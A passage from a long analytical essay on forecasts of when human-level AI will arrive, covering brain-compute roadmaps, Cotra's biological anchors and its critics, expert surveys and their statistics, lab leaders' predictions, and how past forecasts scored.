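Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, gives two dates for each level of detail. Supercomputer prices suggested a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, and prices of ordinary computers suggested one every 6.4 years. The dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough FLOP/s to run a human brain in real time:

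| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The supercomputer column was too optimistic from the start. It implies that $1 million bought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and the roadmap supports this with Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 1.7×10¹⁵ that year but cost about $100 million. By 2025, $1 million bought roughly 5×10¹⁶ FLOP/s in graphics cards, not counting the computers to put them in. The supercomputer trend implies 4×10¹⁹ for that year and the ordinary computer trend 2×10¹⁵, so the actual figure was between the two but much closer to the ordinary computer trend. The column's 2019 date for the simplest of the three emulations has passed, and the hardware for it still costs about 20 times the $1 million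 budget.

Larger budgets bring the dates forward. For a $1 billion project, the roadmap subtracts 19 years from the slower dates, which moves 2042 to 2023. That forecast was good, since Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

Frontier does not emulate anyone's brain, because an emulation also requires a scan of the brain and a working knowledge of what its cells do, and cheaper chips provide neither. Someone who had both wouldn't have to wait for faster hardware, because a slow computer can run the same model slowly. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, taking 50 days for each second of activity. The program generated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, which makes the method ill suited to copying a real brain.

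Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated progress in scanning, neuroscience, funding and computing together. He found a significant chance of an emulation before 2064 if emulation is possible. The technology that caused the delay varied between runs. Fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

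### Renting a brain by the hour

AI Impacts made a similar forecast in 2015 using TEPS, a measure of how fast a computer moves data. It estimated that the price of brain-level hardware would fall to $100 an hour sometime between 2022 and 2029.

Whether $100 an hour can yet rent a brain-sized computer depends on what one measures. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision that neural networks use, and rented for around $3 an hour in 2025. At that price, $100 an hour would rent about 33 of them, with a combined 3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is near the bottom of AI Impacts' range for the brain, 0.9×10¹⁶ to 33.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

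The cost of moving data has fallen much more slowly. In late 2025, Nvidia reported that 8,192 H100s had reached 4.1×10¹⁴ TEPS, or 5×10¹⁰ per chip. AI Impacts estimates the brain's capacity at 0.18×10¹⁴ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS, so matching it would take 360 to 12,800 chips, at roughly $1,000 to $38,000 an hour. The forecast was made in terms of TEPS, and it will be wrong on that measure unless TEPS prices fall at least tenfold by 2029.

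### From running a brain to training one

All of these forecasts are based on the cost of a machine that runs a brain-sized network, but training the network can cost far more. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that tried to estimate when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In its guide to the report, the research organisation Epoch AI divides the problem into two questions: how much computing it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could pay for that much.

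For the first question, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of training is enough to produce general intelligence. But it's unclear what counts as the brain's training. It could be one person's childhood or the whole of evolution, so she considered several possibilities, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
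|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
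| Genome | A network that runs as much computing as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The neural-network anchors need the most explanation. Cotra assumed a network that does about as much computing as a brain for each "subjective second", the time a person would take to handle the same data. (For reading, that is three or four words.) Larger networks need more training examples, and she estimated how many from experience with existing networks. The training cost is then:

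training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon, the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. The effect of a change is clear at once if the network predicts the next word, but might take years to appear if it is learning to run a company. Cotra used horizons from one second to 10⁹ seconds and considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

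For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any given time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the objections to this calculation and tries replacing it with one based on thermodynamics.

For the second question, how much training is affordable, Cotra multiplied three trends:

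affordable training in a given year = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020

She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is then the share of her weighted estimates that fall below the amount of computing affordable that year. This probability reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 (which she rounded to 2050), and 78% in 2100.

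### A lifetime of computing, already passed

The lifetime anchor is simple enough to check by hand. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Several language models have used more than that in training:

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2×10²⁵ | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 3.3 |
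| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5×10²⁵ | 50 |

Meta published the Llama figure, and the DeepSeek figure follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The GPT figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), an essay on Cotra's report, quotes from a secondary source. Google's PaLM had already used 2.5×10²⁴ operations in 2022, according to Epoch AI.

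None of these models could do everything that people do, so 10²⁴ FLOP wasn't enough with the methods their makers used. Cotra had expected this and raised her estimate for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also noticed that a low figure would imply that systems like AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, were already quite likely to be transformative. None of the models in the table comes near 10²⁸ FLOP.

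The brain figure may also be too low. A lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and to 10³⁰ FLOP at 10²¹ FLOP/s, a rate Carlsmith calls "unlikely". That machines have passed 10²⁴ FLOP therefore doesn't prove that people learn more efficiently than they do.

The models also use computation differently from a brain. Someone who read four words a second for 32 years without sleeping would get through 4 billion words. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much text, but it uses less than 10¹² operations to process each one. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has 2.5×10¹⁴ operations available for each word. Because the model processes far more text with far less computation per token, the two totals are within a factor of 40 of each other. A person also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and the lifetime anchor doesn't count any computation for that.

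### What went wrong with 2052

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, largely because she required less of the AI than before. Her report had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most research on AI itself would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly bring about the rest. That work also seemed easier to learn with short horizons. In early 2026 she was again raising her expectations of AI progress. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated that year. A few weeks later, in a post there titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

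The original median was late mainly because Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her report's assumptions with Epoch AI's data and finds that she was close on spending and chip prices. However, she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured gain was about 200%. Together with longer training runs, this faster progress made effective training compute grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that her assumptions implied.

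The difference between the two growth rates moves the projected date by about ten years. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's middle anchors are around a trillion times higher. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach them in 22 years, in 2042, while growth of 10.7 times a year would reach them in just under 12, in 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow.

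Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mostly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to train a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a gain of about 72% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers had been able to work directly on the AlexNet benchmark and could not do the same for transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where most of the obvious gains have already been made. Cotra had said in her report that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least.

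Later versions of Cotra's model provide a more direct test of how much this input matters. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. This doesn't show that 2030 is right, because the rerun keeps the same guesses about how much training is enough. Nothing has yet refuted 2052 either. Astral Codex Ten says it is no longer plausible, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who define AGI more strictly, still expect it around that time or later.

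### Can biology constrain a machine's design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He objected that an AI needn't use computing the way a brain or evolution does, so the amount they use doesn't show how much an AI needs. That depends on the AI's design, which nobody knows yet. If researchers find a much better design, the date moves by an amount that they could not have predicted from biological figures.

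Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), and once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. His position is harder to defend because most earlier forecasts of this kind, a group that includes Moravec's and Kurzweil's, had been too early. In Astral Codex Ten's account, he answers that Moravec's date was too early because Moravec ignored training. He thought an anchor for training, if one is needed at all, should lie somewhere between a childhood and evolution, since a child is already an efficient learner and evolution produced one mostly by chance. He also thought that new methods would, on balance, bring AI forward.

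In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended a weaker use of the figures. If training one enormous network by known methods would work, the year when that becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and better designs can only make that date earlier. This fits Carlsmith's view that his figures show what is enough and not what is necessary. But the argument also assumes that computing continues to get cheaper. Regulation or a lack of suitable training data could delay an AI beyond that date.

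Another reply is that AI design isn't independent of biology. Researchers borrowed the idea of neural networks from the brain, and brains and chips both have to work with limited energy and slow communication. The brain is therefore some evidence, though it can't narrow a range that runs from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Both sides can cite events since 2021 in their favor. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress has come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and that no new method has overturned her framework. It also finds that the odd anchors had little effect, since the median barely changes when all anchors are removed except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

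*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Scott Alexander's article, calls this defence alarming. It argues that nobody would trust the rest of an economist's forecast if it looked reasonable only because two absurd scenarios cancelled out. The essay accepts that five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, usually combine to give an answer within a factor of five, but only if each guess has some connection to the truth. It also argues that AI methods did change. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training as GPT-4, compared with a roughly hundredfold increase between earlier generations, and much of its improvement came from letting the model work for longer on each question. One commenter replied that this soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

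Yudkowsky's objection seems right about the anchors, which are too far apart to narrow down the required amount of compute by much. The forecast depended mostly on growth rates, which were not derived from biology. Some later forecasters have drawn the same conclusion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also calculates when enough effective compute will be available, but bases the required amount on measurements of what AI systems can do.

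### Ten steps to below 1%

A brain figure can also support a very late date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at somewhere between 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They split this into ten conditions and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met:

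| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running a human-equivalent costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
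| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product of the probabilities is 0.4%. The lowest, a 16% chance that the AI would be cheap enough to run, depends heavily on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that an AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of this. They thought that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, so the AGI would have to manage with a thousandth of the brain's computing power. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 17%, close to their 16%.

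Recent hardware prices are consistent with their starting point. At $3 an hour for an H100, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s costs $300,000 to $3 million an hour. But at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 is enough, and its $3 an hour is already below $25 an hour. Centring the same bell curve on 10¹⁵ raises the factor from 16% to about 79%.

The prices of existing AI systems also suggest that 16% is too low. In late 2025, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for text written by Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the time. At 50 tokens a second, an hour of writing cost $4.50, plus a charge for the text the model read. That model couldn't do all human work, and a better one might need much more computing for each task. Still, it did a good deal of skilled work for less than $25 an hour, on hardware that by their brain figure provides only a tiny fraction of the computing a person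 uses.

Correcting this factor from 16% to 79% raises the total only to 2%, so the early dates still look unlikely. If only desk work matters, robots can be left out, which raises the total to just over 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but they argue that each step is necessary and say they adjusted each probability for the success of the earlier ones. The adjustment is the more doubtful part of this defense. AI that can do most mental work and learn faster than people could help to design robots, chips and factories, but they expect this to speed up hardware only a little because the physics of semiconductors already limits gains in energy efficiency.

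The last five conditions don't concern brains or computers, and their probabilities multiply to 38%. Someone certain of every technical step would still give transformative AGI by 2043 less than even odds, unless they thought war and regulation were less likely to stop it than these estimates imply.

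## Surveys, forecasting panels and individual experts

Cotra chose her own weights for the anchors, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose their ten probabilities, so forecasts based on the brain still depend heavily on personal judgement. Surveys collect that judgement directly. Respondents can consider factors that nobody has put into a model, but no one else can check how they arrived at a date. They also have little time to think, since the best-known survey takes about 15 minutes.

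### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run that survey four times, each time trying to contact everyone who published at certain leading venues in a recent year. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and later rounds added three more conferences and a journal. Katja Grace, who leads the project, describes the procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gives the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI's dangers have no special reason to take part. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders. Most questions go to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the similar one about full automation of labour.

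| Fielded | Responses analysed | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The latest round appeared only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its dates come from the press account in Portfolio. (Portfolio gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 round, a difference too small to matter.)

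The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months between the second and third rounds, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The newly added venues don't explain the jump, because their authors held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 moved later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier. Respondents are therefore probably not working out the HLMI date from their views on particular tasks.

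*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, also suggests that forecast dates were not getting steadily earlier before ChatGPT. It reports a 50% date of 2060 for its version of HLMI. It also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that those researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner.

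### From individual answers to one curve

The curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three points is a gamma distribution, which is lopsided and has two adjustable numbers. They then average the heights of all the curves in each year:

P(year) = [F₁(year) + F₂(year) + … + F_N(year)] ÷ N

Here F₁(year) is the first respondent's fitted probability that HLMI will be feasible by that year, and N is the number of respondents.

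Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found some poor fits. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, and in the worst cases the third point has no effect on the fit. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, when Adamczewski used flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

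The method for combining the curves matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. Among people who named the year by which full automation would be 50% likely, the mean answer was 784,000 years from now and the median was 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this, but a confident minority can still pull the average well away from the typical view. Asked for the chance of full automation within 50 years, respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 25%.

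The ordinary average also barely changes when a forecaster gives a tiny probability instead of a small one. If two forecasters say 1% and 10%, their average is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use this method with the survey, because many fitted curves come so close to 0% or 100% that they would determine the result by themselves.

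He settled on the median of the probabilities, while saying that he had very little confidence that it was better than the mean. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast:

| 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116. The merged forecast reaches 80% before either of the others because it uses a median, which is not affected by how extreme the doubters are. With a mean, a minority who think full automation is centuries away can keep the curve below 80% for a very long time.

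The merged date of 2073 shows why 2047 shouldn't be quoted alone, but it isn't the experts' real forecast either, because it combines answers to two questions that respondents evidently understood differently. Adamczewski himself advises against reducing the survey to a single year, and the spread of answers supports this. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of respondents gave anything from 7 to 50 years, or roughly 2030 to 2073. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the average opinion but wouldn't narrow that range.

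### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation was still 56 years in the latest round, and it is even stranger in the raw answers. In 2023 the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about full automation gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

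The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. It's unclear which answer is better, because the first person may give too much weight to one hard case, or the second may overlook hard cases altogether. AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by asking some respondents to name a hard task before the HLMI question.

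As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same rate, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This only modestly supports the earlier date, because matching people in one research area is much easier than matching them at everything.

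Adamczewski found that news reports cited the earlier date, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), far more often than the date for full automation, although AI Impacts gives the two equal prominence.

### Who answers, and when

AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of these, 18,459 went to working addresses, and 15% of those recipients responded. In the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed 472 responses from people it had invited by mistake.

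Response rates of 10 to 15% are normal for a survey this large, and they bias the results only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 by looking up details of many non-respondents. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier, so a complete sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. These checks can't rule out that researchers who find the subject silly delete the email, though AI Impacts thinks there are few of them.

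The shortage of people from the leading AI companies may matter more. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents them, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws respondents from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. In those interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

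Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the views of staff at the AI company Anthropic with those of American adults. By 2030, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs. The study is Anthropic's own, and its staff have a financial interest in the company's success. They also have more experience of what AI can do for them. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public say that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. Both the financial interest and the experience could make staff expect faster progress, and the survey can't separate the two.

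The latest AI Impacts results are also old, since the researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication. The HLMI date has moved by 13 years in less time than that, so 2042 may be a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now.

### Other surveys and panels

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 answered. The median answers across all four groups were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Many respondents had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers. The 29 respondents from the most-cited group gave a median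 of 2050 for a 50% chance.

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. People can change their forecasts at any time, which keeps the combined forecast current but also lets it swing with the news. Its question on the first general AI system requires a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and reach set scores on two written tests. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032.

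The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions). Both groups answer the same questions, so their answers can be compared directly.

| Forecast | Asked in | 50% date | What machines must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 2040 | Most professions, as well as a typical person |
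| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 2060 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2024 | 2042 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2024 | 2098 | Every occupation, on the same terms |
| Metaculus | 2026 | 2032 | Pass a fixed set of tests, one with a robot |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Nearly all desk work, better than top professionals |
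| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | The same |

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an earlier date for HLMI than forecasters gave for AI meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and the definitions don't readily explain why. HLMI could do everything in the Institute's definition and physical work too, so it should come later, apart from any delay before the AI goes on sale. The two sets of forecasts also came from different people, in different years and under different instructions, and any of these differences could matter more than the definition.

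Experts on the panel also disagree a great deal with one another. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, summarises some of its earlier results. Asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less. For the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, or substantially help to, the corresponding figures were 81% and 30%. (These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize.)

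The panel was asked to predict what share of its own members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the answer was 23%. This result became widely known in a misleading form, as when Wladawsky-Berger writes that experts see only a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030. A forecaster who was certain that the scenario wouldn't happen could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of their colleagues to judge it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. Asking about the panel's future judgment is useful because some outcomes are too vague to settle any other way, but it makes the answers easy to misquote.

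### Laboratory leaders and sceptics

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates than the median expert. Wladawsky-Berger says they forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists forecasts of 2027 to 2029 for Sam Altman of OpenAI and 2029 for Elon Musk of xAI.

Such lists omit most of what each person said. The entry for Altman cites a 2024 blog post, but his best-known post of that year, *The Intelligence Age*, predicts no year for human-level AI. It says superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and might take longer. Three thousand days would mean late 2032. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In the October 2026 poll of researchers by the news site Cybernews, fewer than a quarter thought even AGI existed, so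 a list that gives only Musk's second date makes his record look better than it is.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more careful in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take people weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so 2026 is not his median estimate.

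All three men run companies that raise very large sums from investors who expect rapid progress, which gives them a reason to predict it. They also see unreleased systems and internal results before outsiders do, so their forecasts are worth considering even after discounting them for this incentive.

Sceptics often doubt current methods rather than a particular date. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% that current methods are enough, according to Playtech. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% of respondents believed that a breakthrough was needed but didn't expect a long wait. The poll was small and defined AGI loosely.

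Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Their argument is mostly about adoption, so it could be right even if a laboratory builds AGI soon. Scott Alexander, whose median for AGI is 2034, cites their view as one reason to assign some probability to dates after 2045.

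Alexander's own reasons for expecting a delay are more technical. In Astral Codex Ten he suggests that AI may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. It might also fail to learn continuously on the job, or run short of computing power around 2028. But he thinks AI that helps to improve AI could speed up progress, though he doesn't know by how much.

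Other forecasters also disagree on that last point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave about even odds that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. People who agree about today's systems can still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive if they disagree about how much progress will accelerate.

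### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom's survey put the 10% date for HLMI at 2022. HLMI did not arrive by then, but events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Forecasts of narrower tasks provide a better test.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked which tasks AI could do by February 2023. It counted 10 milestones reached, while the researchers surveyed had expected 9. It also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as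 long (0.26) or to happen correspondingly sooner (0.29).

These scores depend on debatable decisions about what AI could already do. Commenters disagreed about whether it could translate as well as a bilingual person, beat the best StarCraft players or write a good school essay. Counting just the essay as achieved would have changed the researchers' score to 0.24, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

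Another problem is that AI Impacts asks when a leading laboratory could do something within a year if it tried, and laboratories don't try everything. Researchers had given AI a 90% chance of being able to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then. No AI had done it, probably because no laboratory had seriously tried. The scorer counted this as a failed forecast, although the researchers may well have been right about what was possible.

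The researchers were also lucky with the date of the test. Part of their success depended on ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, so a check a few months earlier would have found fewer milestones met.

The 2022 survey did much worse on near-term tasks. One commenter, who had been scoring the 2016 forecasts separately, pointed out that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that AI had already reached. The scorer agreed that many of these forecasts looked bad, and said the respondents seemed poorly informed about recent developments. But he found that some dates had moved in the right direction, such as the median for writing a top-forty song, which had fallen from ten years to about five.

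Experts in one part of AI research evidently don't necessarily know what the newest systems can do, let alone what the next ones will do. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about their respondents, who are experts in research and not in forecasting. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but not at AI research, and nobody has shown that their track record carries over to questions decades away.

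The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made some forecasts that people can check much sooner. They concern the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In this case the time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be by the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours:

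| Group | Horizon by end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the experts' median is 2030. They may expect progress to slow, or the medians may come from different people, since each is for a separate question. Many of the experts may also not have compared their answers. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is much closer to the date that the same rate would give.

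## Dates extrapolated from measured AI performance

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the time horizon for the end of 2026, METR had already tested a model that exceeded the forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon of that model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4 hours.

Many recent forecasts extend measurements like this one instead of starting from the brain or a poll. The forecaster assumes the trend will continue and calculates when it will reach a level that stands for human performance, such as completing a task that takes a person a year. This method doesn't require an estimate of how much computing the brain does, but the forecaster still has to choose which years of the trend to extend and decide what the end point means.

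### How METR measures a time horizon

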